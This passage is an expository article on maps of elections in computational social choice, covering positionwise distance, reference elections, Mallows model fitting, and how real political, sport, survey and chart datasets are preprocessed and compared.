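Because the matrix contains shares, two elections can be compared even if they have different numbers of voters. A small electorate still affects the result, because chance has more influence on its shares. The two elections must have the same number of candidates, so comparisons of real elections often begin by reducing them all to a common number of candidates. The DAP distance, which compares elections by their diversity, agreement and polarization, does not have this requirement.

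### Different elections with the same matrix

The frequency matrix records how often voters place each candidate in each position, but not which placements occur on the same ballot. For example, suppose two elections each have six voters and candidates A, B and C. In one, every possible ranking appears once. In the other, the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B appear twice each. In both elections, every candidate comes first, second and third twice, so every matrix entry is 1/3 and the positionwise distance is zero.

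Yet the elections differ in their one-to-one contests. In the election with all six rankings, every contest is a 3–3 tie. In the other, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4–2, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The isomorphic swap distance between the two elections is 3, a third of the largest value possible for their size.

Such coincidences become more common as elections grow. Boehmer and colleagues used exhaustive search to count how many small elections remain different after any renaming of candidates and reordering of voters, and how many of these the positionwise distance can distinguish. It separates all ten elections with three candidates and three voters. With four candidates, it separates the 762 elections with four voters into 465 groups, and the 4,095 elections with five voters into 1,746. For those 4,095 elections, a summary based on the results of one-to-one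 contests gave only 513 groups, and one based on Borda scores, which award points by position, gave 131.

In *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023) measured how much elections with the same position matrix can differ. They generated 480 elections with 8 candidates and 80 voters. From each election's matrix, they generated 100 pairs of new elections with that same matrix and computed the isomorphic swap distance within each pair. For about half of the matrices, the two elections in the most distant pair were more than 20% of the maximum distance apart. In all of these matrices, the shares of voters ranking each candidate in each position were fairly even. Where voters largely agreed, elections with the same matrix were much more alike. The method did not sample all possible elections evenly, so the largest possible distances may be greater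 than those found.

The matrix also gives little information about who would win one-to-one contests. Of the 480 elections, 94 had no Condorcet winner, but 92 of these had a matrix that could also come from an election with one. On average, 2.6 different candidates could be the Condorcet winner with the same matrix. This does not affect experiments on rules that award points by position, because the matrix contains all the information those rules use. But under rules based on one-to-one majorities, two elections at positionwise distance zero may have different winners.

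The matrix preserved clear traces of how voters' preferences were organised, at least in the generated elections that Boehmer and colleagues tested. They also checked whether each matrix could have come from an election in which all ballots fit a single left-to-right order of the candidates. This was possible only when the original election had such an order. The same held for two other kinds of structure.

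In *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections*, Boehmer and colleagues make a broader check by comparing the positionwise distance with the isomorphic swap distance across 340 elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters. They report a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would mean that the two distances rise and fall in exact proportion. The distance based on one-to-one contests had a correlation of 0.708, but is itself hard to compute. For pairs in which both elections came from impartial culture, the positionwise correlation was only 0.481, because such elections are all about equally far apart and the differences that remain are mostly chance. The positionwise distance is thus better at separating broad families of elections than at ordering the members of one family.

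### Four reference elections

The distance between two elections is hard to interpret without knowing the greatest possible distance. Szufa points out that two elections five apart are very different if the maximum is six, but quite similar if it is fifty. Researchers therefore add four extreme elections to a comparison as reference points.

- Identity: all voters cast the same ballot. This is complete agreement.
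- Uniformity: every possible ballot appears equally often. Taken together, the voters do not favour any candidate over another.
- Antagonism: half of the voters rank the candidates in one order and half in exactly the opposite order. This is a conflict between two united camps.
- Stratification: all voters put the same half of the candidates above the other half, and every order within each half appears equally often. Voters agree on who belongs in the upper group and on nothing else.

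The positionwise distances between them, as shares of the maximum, barely change with the number of candidates once there are about a dozen. The values below follow from formulas that Szufa and colleagues derive.

| Pair | 4 candidates | 12 candidates | Limit for many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and uniformity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Antagonism and stratification | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
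| Identity and antagonism | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Uniformity and stratification | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Identity and stratification | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Uniformity and antagonism | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Identity and uniformity are as far apart as two elections can be, and most generated elections fall among the four matrices. These four were chosen partly for convenience. For four or five candidates, a computer search found other sets of matrices that are even further apart, but Szufa and colleagues saw no way to extend those sets to larger elections.

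Under the isomorphic swap distance, antagonism is as far from identity as uniformity is, and its distance from uniformity also seems to approach the maximum as the number of candidates grows. The positionwise distance puts antagonism only half the maximum away from uniformity, so it makes a split electorate look more like a disorganised one than it is, though few real elections fall in that region. Distances based on one-to-one contests put antagonism and uniformity at distance zero, because every contest is a tie in both.

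An election can also lie exactly at a reference point without being the election the point is named after. Take the four ballots A, B, C, D; A, C, B, D; D, B, C, A; and D, C, B, A. The voters are divided over A and D, but their views of B and C are unrelated to that division. Yet their frequency matrix is the same as if two voters had cast A, B, C, D and two had cast the reverse. Similarly, elections with voters and candidates placed at random on a sphere land near uniformity, close to impartial culture, because every candidate is equally likely to take any position on a ballot. Unlike in impartial culture, though, candidates near each other on the sphere tend to be ranked close together.

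### Drawing a map and reading it

A map of elections shows the distances between many elections in one picture. Szufa and colleagues took 480 generated elections, the four reference points and 80 intermediate points between those four, and computed the positionwise distance for each of the 158,766 pairs. They then used the Kamada–Kawai algorithm to place each election as a dot on a plane. The algorithm treats each pair of dots as joined by a spring whose resting length is the distance between the two elections, and moves the dots to reduce the stretching and squeezing of the springs as far as possible. Only the distances between dots matter, because the horizontal and vertical directions have no meaning.

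No arrangement of dots on a plane can reproduce all the distances between the elections. At most three dots can be equally far from one another, but the 20 impartial-culture elections in the collection are all at roughly the same distance from one another. To measure this distortion, Szufa and colleagues generated ten collections for each of four sizes and compared the distances on the plane with the original ones.

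| Candidates | Average correlation | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.966 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.969 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.974 | 21% |

Distortion here is the percentage by which the larger of the drawn and original distances exceeds the smaller. For example, at 25% distortion, two elections whose original distance is 0.5 of the maximum might be drawn 0.4 or 0.625 of the maximum apart.

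The two columns measure different things. The correlation is high mostly because elections that are far apart are drawn far apart. The distortion is a relative error, so a small misplacement produces a large distortion when two elections are close together. When Szufa and colleagues left out pairs closer than a tenth of the maximum distance, the average distortion for their main map of 100-candidate elections was 16%. It ranged from 7% for impartial culture to 29% for urn elections, many of which lie in the middle of the map, where springs pull on them from all sides.

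A map is therefore a good guide to which region an election falls in and which large groups lie near each other. It is less reliable for identifying the election most similar to a given one, so Szufa and colleagues checked their observations against the underlying distances.

The correlation of 0.97 also covers only the step from positionwise distances to the plane. The information lost in reducing elections to frequency matrices is reflected instead in the 0.745 correlation with the isomorphic swap distance. Two dots that almost touch may represent quite different elections, either because the map places them too close together or because their matrices are similar even though their votes differ.

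### Why elections with few candidates look alike

The maps for 10, 20 and 100 candidates look very similar, with each statistical culture in roughly the same place. The map for four candidates keeps the general outline but is less informative, because only 24 different ballots are possible and elections from very different models share many of them.

Faliszewski, Sornat and Szufa (2021), in *The Complexity of Subelection Isomorphism Problems*, computed the smallest number of voters that one must delete from each of two elections to make them isomorphic. They generated elections with 50 voters and 4, 7 or 10 candidates from several models, including impartial culture, the urn and Mallows models and a one-dimensional Euclidean model. They compared 1,000 pairs of elections for each combination of two models. With four candidates, deleting 20% to 50% of the voters was often enough, which left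 at least 25 matching ballots. With ten candidates, they typically had to delete 85% to 97% of the voters, which left between one and eight.

Much of the likeness between elections with four candidates is coincidence. With 50 voters and 24 possible ballots, an average of about two voters cast each ballot. Two impartial-culture elections of this size would have around 31 of their 50 ballots in common on average, even before renaming candidates to improve the match. With ten candidates, they would almost certainly have none in common until the candidates were renamed to make one pair match.

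This test counts only identical ballots, so it exaggerates the differences between larger elections. Two ballots ranking ten candidates count as a complete mismatch even if they differ by a single swap. With ten candidates, the most common ballot in an urn election accounted for 21% of voters on average at α = 0.1 and 49% at α = 0.5, and urn elections remained relatively similar to one another. In Mallows elections, the most common ballot accounted for only about 2% of voters, because the model produces near-copies of the central ranking and few exact ones. Although high overlap is strong evidence that two elections are alike, low overlap is weak evidence that they differ, because two Mallows elections can have hardly any ballots in common while their voters agree to the same degree.

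Small elections remain a problem because the overlap is high for nearly every combination of statistical cultures. If a culture closely matches a real election with only four or five candidates, such as one held by the American Psychological Association, the match is weak evidence for that culture, since others would probably match almost as well.

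## Political, sport and survey elections reduced to ten candidates

Elections with four or five candidates look alike whatever their source, so comparing real and generated elections requires more candidates than most real elections have. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) made such a comparison, and Szufa and colleagues extended it in 2025. Both used only elections with at least ten candidates. A higher minimum would have made the maps more interesting but left very few elections to plot.

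### The eleven datasets

Eight of the datasets come from PrefLib. The researchers considered 36 collections there and rejected 28. Thirteen of the rejected collections, including the Debian, Netflix and APA elections, had too few candidates. Others had only a handful of voters, contained too many ties or consisted of approval ballots. The researchers excluded the San Francisco and Oakland data because of entries such as "1, 1, 1", which they treated as errors. They collected the other three datasets themselves, on the Tour de France, the Giro d'Italia and speed skating.

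| Dataset | Type | Elections used | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish general election | Political | 2 | 13 | 54,011 |
| Glasgow council | Political | 13 | 11 | 8,758 |
| Aspen council | Political | 1 | 11 | 2,459 |
| ERS | Political | 13 | 12 | 988 |
| Figure skating | Sport | 40 | 23 | 9 |
| Speed skating | Sport | 13 | 14 | 196 |
| Tour de France | Sport | 12 | 55 | 22 |
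| Giro d'Italia | Sport | 23 | 152 | 20 |
| T-shirt designs | Survey | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| Sushi, short list | Survey | 1 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Cities and countries | Survey | 2 | 42 | 392 |

In the sport data, the voters are judges, laps or stages. For the three new datasets, the researchers deleted competitors and rankings until every remaining competitor appeared in at least 70% of the rankings and every remaining ranking covered at least 70% of the competitors, so a cyclist who abandoned the Tour in its first week would normally be deleted.

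Szufa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other choices were judgement calls. They kept only ERS elections with at least 500 voters, which excludes the smaller organisations. They also rejected the Minneapolis data because it had incomplete ballots, although most of the Irish, Glasgow and ERS ballots are incomplete too.

### One ballot's path through the preprocessing

The positionwise distance, as both papers used it, requires complete ballots and the same number of candidates in each election. Suppose a voter in Dublin North, where 12 candidates stood, ranks only A, B and C. A program turns this ballot into a complete ranking of ten candidates as follows.

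1. It collects all original ballots that begin A, B, C and name a fourth choice, draws one at random and copies that choice, say D. It then does the same with the original ballots that begin A, B, C, D and name a fifth choice, and copies F.
2. If no original ballot begins A, B, C, D, F and continues, the program fills the other seven places at random, for example with K, E, L, H, G, J and I.
3. Once every ballot is complete, the program works out each candidate's average position and keeps the ten best. If J and K drop out, the ballot becomes A, B, C, D, F, E, L, H, G, I.
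4. To make one election for the map, the program picks one of the dataset's elections at random and draws 100 of its ballots, putting each back before the next draw. If it picks Dublin North, this ballot has about a 1 in 440 chance of being among them.

The finished ballot orders 45 pairs of candidates. Of these orderings, 24 follow from the voter's own choices, assuming the voter prefers A, B and C to everyone else. Another 11 follow from choices copied from other voters, and the remaining 10 are random.

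Copying assumes that voters who agree at the top of their ballots also agree further down. That may be wrong if people who stop after three names care less about the remaining candidates, or know less about them, than people who continue. Matching ballots also run out quickly. Twelve candidates can fill the first five places in 95,040 ways, more than twice the number of voters in Dublin North. Once no original ballot matches the places filled so far, none can match a longer beginning either, so all the remaining places are filled at random.

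The last step affects small and large elections differently. It takes a small sample of the real votes in Dublin North, but in figure skating it produces 100 votes from nine judges by using each judge's ranking about 11 times. Those 100 votes contain at most nine different rankings.

The program draws 15 elections from each dataset, regardless of how many originals the dataset has, for a total of 165. The 60 political elections come from 29 originals, and 15 of them are samples of the same Aspen contest. The 45 survey elections come from four originals. The 165 elections are therefore much weaker evidence than 165 separate contests would be.

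### How completion can change an election

Random completion usually makes an electorate look less united. Suppose all voters agree on the order of ten candidates but each ranks only the top three. Filling the last seven places at random produces an election almost half the maximum distance from identity, even though the voters submitted identical rankings.

Copying can also have the opposite effect. If a single voter in this electorate ranks all ten candidates, the program copies that voter's last seven choices onto every other ballot, and the election becomes an identity election. Both effects can occur at once in real data, because the program has many ballots to copy from when a beginning is common and few or none when it is rare.

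Faliszewski and colleagues measured the first effect in generated elections with 16 candidates and 192 voters. They cut off each ballot after a fixed number of places and spread the missing candidates evenly over the empty places, as random completion does on average. When ballots kept at least half of the candidates, the elections moved by less than a fifth of the largest distance in the data, and for most models by less than a tenth. The most orderly elections moved furthest, while impartial culture hardly moved because it was already close to uniformity. Many real voters rank fewer than half of the candidates, which could make the shift larger.

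### Where the real elections lie

The real elections occupy only a small part of the map. All of them except several sport elections are closer to uniformity than to identity.

The political elections form the clearest group. Those from Irish constituencies, Glasgow wards, trade unions and professional bodies lie close together, although they differ greatly in size and stakes. They are near Mallows elections and high-dimensional Euclidean elections. Szufa and colleagues note that the sushi survey is surprisingly similar to the political elections.

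The sushi survey's ballots were complete, and the program did not have to remove any candidates. The result therefore shows that a real electorate can lie in this region without completion, but not that the political elections would stay there if their voters had ranked everyone. The sushi and political elections are also similar only in the amount and pattern of agreement among voters, since people presumably disagree about sushi and councillors for different reasons.

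The T-shirt survey lies among the Mallows elections, somewhat towards stratification, which suggests that the 30 voters partly agreed on which designs were better. The survey of cities and countries lies almost on top of impartial culture.

Sport elections are spread much more widely and mostly lie closer to identity. The Giro d'Italia is the exception. Its elections began with an average of 152 riders, and the program kept only the ten with the best average placings. Those ten are probably close in ability and may finish in a different order from stage to stage, even if nearly all of them regularly beat the rest of the field. Dropping the other riders may therefore have removed much of the agreement in the original results.

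None of the real elections lies near antagonism, but this is weaker evidence against deep division in the political data, where truncated ballots can hide part of it. If two equal camps hold exactly opposite views of ten candidates but each voter ranks only the top five, the program fills the lower half of every ballot at random. The completed election is then 0.24 of the maximum distance from antagonism, about half as far as uniformity is.

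However, ballots that didn't need completing show a similar pattern. The complete sushi ballots aren't near antagonism either. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) maps real approval elections, which have no rankings to complete, and most of them have very low polarization. Ballots from French presidential elections are relatively polarized.

Mallows elections pass through the region where the real elections lie, while urn elections are further away on average. The 2021 paper therefore suggested the Mallows model for experimenters who want only one statistical culture. Faliszewski and colleagues later compared unprocessed ballots and disputed the negative assessment of the urn model.

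### One Mallows parameter for each type

To find realistic settings, Szufa and colleagues tried 1,001 values of norm-φ between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 100 elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters and computed their average positionwise distance from the real elections of each type. They then chose the value with the smallest average distance for each type. The table adds the equivalent plain φ for ten candidates and the average number of candidate pairs that a ballot orders differently from the central ranking.

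| Type | Best norm-φ | Plain φ | Reversed pairs, of 45 | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.750 | 0.83 | 16.9 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| Survey | 0.730 | 0.82 | 16.4 | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| Sport | 0.534 | 0.68 | 12.0 | 0.27 | 0.080 |
| All | 0.700 | 0.80 | 15.8 | 0.22 | 0.106 |

A norm-φ of 0.750 is nearer to impartial culture than to unanimity, but the top candidate of the central ranking still comes first on about 20% of ballots, twice as often as under impartial culture. At the norm-φ value for sport elections, the share is about 33%.

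The distances are fractions of the distance between identity and uniformity, which is 33 for ten candidates. A distance of 0.15 is therefore about 5 in the original units. This means that turning the frequency matrix of a generated election into that of a real one would require moving candidates by an average of half a place per ballot. For sport, the average is almost nine-tenths of a place.

Even a perfect model would not bring this distance to zero, because 100 ballots never reproduce a model's probabilities exactly. Impartial-culture elections of this size lie an average of 0.09 from uniformity, although the model approaches uniformity as the number of ballots grows. Here the real and generated elections are both samples, so chance affects both. The distance of 0.15 for political elections is therefore a fairly good fit.

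The sport distance is larger partly because sport elections vary so much. The best-fitting norm-φ is 0.05 for one figure skating event, for example, and 0.76 for one speed skating race. The single value for sport, 0.534, is a compromise that may not suit any particular competition. Mallows elections generated at that value are about half the maximum distance from the figure skating event, even though the Mallows model describes that event well at 0.05.

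Szufa and colleagues recommend a norm-φ between 0.7 and 0.8 for elections that should closely resemble real ones, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the full range. The narrower range suits the political and survey elections in this collection, but even the wider one omits the most unanimous skating events.

### Fitting models through expected frequency matrices

Generating 100 elections for every setting is slow, and chance affects each comparison. *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates the frequency matrix a model would produce with infinitely many voters. Each entry is the probability that a random ballot places a given candidate in a given position.

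For three candidates, a central ranking of A, B, C and φ = 0.5, the Mallows model has this expected matrix:

| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Second | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| Third | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

With three candidates, these numbers can be found by adding up the probabilities of all six rankings. With ten, there are too many rankings to list, but rankings at the same swap distance from the central ranking are equally likely, and only 46 distances are possible. Boehmer and colleagues therefore count how many rankings at each distance put a given candidate in a given position. They build up these counts by adding one candidate at a time, then multiply each count by the probability of each ranking at that distance and add up the results.

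To fit a model to an election, a program calculates the model's expected matrix for each parameter value and picks the value whose matrix has the smallest positionwise distance from the election's matrix. This works for any model whose expected matrix is known. A mixture of models is easy to include because its expected matrix is the weighted average of the models' matrices. If 70% of ballots come from one model and 30% from another, each entry is 0.7 times the first model's entry plus 0.3 times the second's.

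This method does not suit some models. In a Euclidean model that places candidates at random, every candidate is equally likely to end up in any position, so the expected matrix is uniform even though individual elections may be far from uniform. The same is true of the urn model, where each ballot on its own is equally likely to be any ranking. For the Euclidean models, Boehmer and colleagues suggest generating many elections and averaging their distances from the real one, but they do not know how reliable this would be.

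They compared the method's estimates with those from a standard statistical method, which finds the value of the Mallows parameter that makes the observed ballots most probable. Across the 165 real elections, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97 and differed by 0.017 on average and 0.197 at most. For the Mallows model, then, reducing an election to its frequency matrix usually loses little of the information needed to estimate how much voters agree.

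### How well the models fit individual elections

Boehmer and colleagues fitted three models to each of the 165 elections: the Mallows model and two others based on work by Walsh and by Conitzer. The latter two start with a left-to-right order of the candidates and generate ballots in which a voter's support declines on either side of a favourite. In Walsh's version, all such ballots are equally likely, so central candidates are more often the favourite. In Conitzer's, each candidate is equally likely to be the favourite, and a coin toss decides whether the next choice lies to the left or the right. Boehmer and colleagues then applied Mallows noise to these ballots, so they need not fit the order exactly.

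The average distance from the closest of the three models was 0.14. This is well below the 0.22 that Szufa and colleagues found with one parameter for all elections, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.14 is lower partly because each election had its own parameter and was compared with an exact matrix instead of another random sample.

The Mallows model was the closest for all but twenty elections. Using it alone would have raised the average distance by only 0.0007. Walsh's version alone would have raised it by 0.03, and Conitzer's beat Walsh's in only three elections. The paper gives the results for seven elections in detail:

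| Election | Best norm-φ | Mallows distance | Walsh distance | Conitzer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure skating, first | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Figure skating, second | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Figure skating, third | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Speed skating | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Aspen | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Irish | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Cities | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

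The Irish election differs from its Mallows matrix by about as much as chance alone would produce. Aspen is the clearest case where another model fits better, though only slightly.

None of the models fits the first two figure skating events well, and Boehmer and colleagues see finding one that does as an open challenge. The small number of judges may explain much of the poor fit. With nine voters, chance alone would put an impartial-culture election about 0.3 from its own expected matrix. Drawing 100 ballots from the same nine judges does not remove this error. The Tour and the Giro, with about 20 stages per election, have the same problem to a lesser degree, so having few voters probably also explains part of the large sport distance in the earlier fits.

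Boehmer and colleagues also tried mixtures in which some ballots cluster around a central ranking and the others around its reverse. These mixtures reduced the average distance by only about 0.02 compared with an ordinary Mallows model, and for most elections the best share of reversed ballots was close to zero. A divided electorate should show a much larger improvement, so this supports the finding that the collection contains no elections near antagonism. It does not rule out camps whose rankings differ without being opposites. Testing for those would require more general mixtures, which Boehmer and colleagues left for later work.

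### Why the city survey resembles impartial culture

The 2021 paper described the city survey as basically equivalent to a sample from impartial culture. Taken literally, this would mean visitors to the technology exhibition in Patras had no common view of which cities were expensive or which countries had large populations.

In a later warning, Szufa and colleagues describe the ballots as listing only each person's six favourites and note that their method filled the other places at random. It could not copy later choices from other ballots, because no ballot had a seventh choice. Random choices therefore filled 30 of the 36 places on every completed ballot in the city part and 42 of the 48 in the country part. They conclude that this partly explains the likeness to impartial culture, but they do not consider the likeness purely accidental, because they saw no particular structure in the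 votes.

The survey's design suggests that completion explains nearly all of the ballots' apparent randomness. Each visitor ranked six randomly selected cities. After the program reduced the list to ten cities, an average ballot contained fewer than two that the visitor had ranked. The visitor had compared only about one of the 45 pairs on such a ballot. For countries, the average was about 0.6. Even if the visitors had agreed perfectly about prices and populations, their completed ballots would have looked close to random.

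The last row of the table shows a related problem. The survey is so close to uniformity that three quite different models fit it equally well, each at a distance of 0.06.

This also affects the overall results, because the city survey supplies 15 of the 45 survey elections. The fitted norm-φ of 0.730 for surveys therefore partly averages real preferences about sushi and T-shirts with random numbers. When Faliszewski and colleagues left the ballots unfilled and treated unranked options as tied, the closest matches were Mallows elections with a norm-φ of 0.36 for cities and 0.31 for countries, far from impartial culture.

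## Sports results, music charts and indicator rankings

Filling gaps at random made the Patras city survey look like impartial culture. Boehmer and Schaar avoided this problem in their collection of 7,582 elections by deleting the incomplete parts. For brevity, they analysed only 12 of the collection's 25 datasets, omitting a weekly board game ranking and a marble-racing league, among others.

### How a race or a chart becomes a vote

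Any source that ranks candidates can supply a vote. In a Tour de France election, the riders are the candidates, and each stage is one vote, ranking them by their time that day. In the city election, the candidates are 216 cities, and each of the 12 votes ranks them by one indicator of quality of life, such as access to healthcare. The figures come from the website Movehub, not from the Patras survey.

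Boehmer and Schaar call an election time-based if its votes rank the candidates at different times, and criterion-based if they rank the candidates at the same time by different standards. Spotify's daily charts, which list the 200 most-played songs in each of 53 countries, can yield both kinds. One country's charts for a month form a time-based election, and all countries' charts for one day form a criterion-based one. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) pools all the charts, counting each country's chart for each day as a separate vote. The data do not include listener numbers, so a small country's chart counts as much as a large one's.

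The football data consist of power rankings, in which media outlets order American college teams by strength. One outlet's weekly rankings over a season form a time-based election, and all outlets' rankings in one week form a criterion-based one.

In the table below, an election is usable if it still had at least 15 candidates after the deletions. The average number of votes and the number of candidates after deletion cover only usable elections.

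| Dataset | One vote | Usable elections | Average votes | Average candidates, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time-based** | | | | |
| Boxing | One week's top 16 | 31 of 99 | 17 | 20 → 15 |
| Tennis | One week's top 100 | 29 of 29 | 50 | 140 → 62 |
| Football season | One outlet's ranking in one week | 2,422 of 2,746 | 13 | 152 → 157 |
| Monthly Spotify | One day's chart | 632 of 645 | 30 | 307 → 109 |
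| Formula 1 season | One race | 42 of 71 | 13 | 44 → 22 |
| Formula 1 race | One lap | 396 of 454 | 47 | 20 → 18 |
| Tour de France | One stage | 95 of 97 | 20 | 176 → 83 |
| **Criterion-based** | | | | |
| Football week | One outlet's ranking | 415 of 415 | 77 | 220 → 98 |
| Daily Spotify | One country's chart | 357 of 362 | 49 | 2,428 → 21 |
| Universities | One criterion | 4 of 4 | 18.5 | 833 → 123 |
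| Countries | One happiness indicator | 12 of 12 | 14 | 119 → 96 |
| Cities | One quality-of-life indicator | 1 of 1 | 12 | 216 → 216 |

The "boxing" rankings come from the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts league. The table's daily Spotify entry follows Boehmer and Schaar's conference poster because the average of 247.74 songs in their paper appears to be a misprint. The ten daily files that Faliszewski and colleagues examined each contain more than 2,100 songs.

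### What deletion costs

To make an election complete, Boehmer and Schaar delete votes and candidates so that every remaining vote ranks every remaining candidate. They aim to maximize the number of remaining votes multiplied by the number of remaining candidates.

Suppose driver A took part in all four races of a season, B and C in the first three, and D in the first and last. Keeping all four races leaves only A, which gives a block of 4 results. Keeping all four drivers leaves only the first race, which also gives 4. Dropping D and the last race gives the largest block, with three drivers in three races and 9 results. Finding the largest block is NP-hard in general, so Boehmer and Schaar use a fast method that usually finds a good one.

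The losses vary greatly between seasons. PrefLib's *Formula 1 Seasons (00052)* (2022) lists 108 drivers and nine races for 1953, but 20 drivers and 21 races for 2018. Only the 2018 and 2019 seasons are complete without deletions, and 29 of the 71 seasons keep fewer than 15 drivers. Some of these might have kept 15 if the method had aimed for that number instead of the largest block, which can have many races and few drivers.

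The advantage over filling in missing ranks is that every remaining comparison comes from the original data. In the Dublin North example, 21 of the 45 comparisons in a completed ballot were based on other voters' rankings or on chance.

But in time-based data, deletion tends to keep the candidates and votes that change least. A tennis player who falls out of the top 100 in June is removed from the whole year, so the election loses one of the year's largest changes. The effect is probably strongest in boxing, where each weekly list has only 16 fighters and an election needs 15 who appear on every remaining list. Hardly anyone can have entered or left during those weeks, and 68 of the 99 elections don't meet this requirement. Part of the agreement in the boxing data therefore comes from the preprocessing.

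Deletion changes the daily Spotify elections even more. The 53 charts have about 10,600 places in total, filled by some 2,428 songs, so a song appears in only four or five countries on average. The 21 or so songs left after deletion are hits almost everywhere. The resulting complete elections show how countries rank these hits, but no longer show that most charting songs are popular in only a few countries.

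Faliszewski and colleagues kept all the songs and treated those missing from a chart as tied. All ten of their daily Spotify elections then most resembled Mallows elections with a norm-φ of 0.1, which is close to unanimity. This picture is hardly more accurate, because about 84% of song pairs on an average chart consist of two missing songs. Most of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the charts omitting the same songs.

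Deletion would often be a poor choice for political ballots. If most voters rank only a few favourites, a complete election with many candidates can include only the minority who ranked many, and their opinions may be unusual.

### Thirty votes from a dozen

Boehmer and Schaar then created 500 elections of equal size from each dataset. For each new election, they picked a usable election at random, then 15 of its candidates, then 30 of its votes with replacement.

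In the earlier maps, keeping only the ten best Giro d'Italia riders probably removed some of the agreement about who is better. Choosing 15 at random avoids this because the sample will usually include both strong and weak riders.

Drawing 500 elections from every dataset also stops football from dominating the averages. Season-long football elections make up 56% of the original elections in the 12 datasets, but only a twelfth of the sample. The city dataset gets the same weight, although all 500 of its elections come from a single file with 12 votes, PrefLib's *Movehub City Ranking (00050)* (2022).

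Thirty draws from 12 votes include about 11 different votes on average. Each indicator's vote appears 2.5 times on average, but chance may leave one out and include another six times. The 500 elections therefore differ only in which 15 cities they contain and how much weight each indicator gets by chance. They show how sensitive a result is to those two choices, but provide no evidence about other sets of indicators. The university elections have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they are drawn from four original elections with 18 or 19 votes each.

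### Three groups of datasets

Boehmer and Schaar compared the elections by positionwise distance and sorted the datasets into three groups. Five datasets lie fairly close to identity. Another five are about as far from identity as from uniformity. The city and country rankings are clearly closer to uniformity.

The next table shows how much the votes within an election agree. Fifteen candidates form 105 pairs, and two unrelated random rankings order 52.5 of them differently on average.

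| Group | Dataset | Average swap distance between two votes | Pairs that all votes order the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near identity | Boxing | 4.4 | 89% |
| | Monthly Spotify | 8.9 | 74% |
| | Football season | 11.8 | 67% |
| | Football week | 14.4 | 52% |
| | Tennis | 15.4 | 58% |
| Middle | Daily Spotify | 32.1 | 14% |
| | Universities | 32.3 | 9% |
| | Formula 1 race | 32.8 | 5% |
| | Formula 1 season | 36.6 | 8% |
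| | Tour de France | 37.8 | 8% |
| Near uniformity | Countries | 43.8 | under 1% |
| | Cities | 49.2 | under 1% |

The average distance is the better guide, because a single unusual vote can end unanimity on many pairs. For instance, a Formula 1 driver may rank first on most laps but last on the lap with a pit stop.

The swap distances support a grouping that Boehmer and Schaar first made from frequency matrices alone. Across all elections, positionwise distance from identity had a correlation of 1.00 with the Kemeny score, a measure of total disagreement. Within individual datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.93 to 1.

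Elections from the same dataset mostly lie close together. The average positionwise distance between two elections is 7 for boxing, 10 for monthly Spotify elections and 13 for season-long football elections, compared with a largest possible distance of 74.67 for 15 candidates. The most varied datasets are the Tour de France, with an average of 21, and the two Formula 1 datasets, with 20 each.

Some datasets overlap almost completely. For the university rankings, Formula 1 races and daily Spotify charts, two elections from different datasets are on average about as far apart as two from the same dataset. The same holds for the Tour de France and Formula 1 seasons. Boehmer and Schaar conclude that it hardly matters whether competitors drive cars or ride bicycles. This is plausible for two sports in which the same people compete repeatedly on different days, but university criteria and the laps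 of a motor race share no such process.

Boehmer and Schaar suggest that experimenters need only a few datasets from each group, partly because datasets within a group also tended to give similar results in their tests of ballot structure and voting rules.

### Why some rankings change so little

Four of the five datasets near identity are time-based, but the two Formula 1 datasets and the Tour are also time-based and are not near identity. The datasets differ in what each vote is based on. Tennis players keep the points from a tournament for about a year, so two rankings a week apart use mostly the same results. Music charts have no such rule, but people often listen to playlists that change slowly. A Tour stage, however, ranks riders only by that day's performance.

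To test whether the order of the votes matters, Boehmer and Schaar took the original elections, kept only the candidates who appear in every vote, and compared the real order with a random one. In tennis, a pair of players swapped places an average of 1.31 times over a year in the real order and 4.43 times after shuffling. In the Tour, the averages were 4.63 and 4.84, so consecutive stages were only slightly more alike than stages in random order.

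The correlation between how far apart two votes were in time and how much they differed was 0.93 for tennis, 0.86 for monthly Spotify and 0.70 for boxing, but 0.05 or less for the Tour and both Formula 1 datasets. Shuffling the laps within a race raised the average number of swaps from 8.96 to 11.96, so neighbouring laps are alike even though the ranking does not drift steadily over the race.

Fifty weekly tennis rankings contain far less independent information than fifty separate judgements, so one should not count them as fifty independent voters. A statistical culture that draws its ballots independently cannot reproduce the gradual change in these rankings, though it might still match their overall level of agreement.

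Weekly football is the one criterion-based dataset near identity. Boehmer and Schaar attribute this to the outlets all judging the strength of the teams, a question that arguably has a true answer. The outlets have also watched the same games. In the season-long elections, an outlet's successive rankings differ by about 125 swaps for most of the season and by about 100 near the end, probably because it takes time to see how good the teams are.

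### City rankings and antagonism

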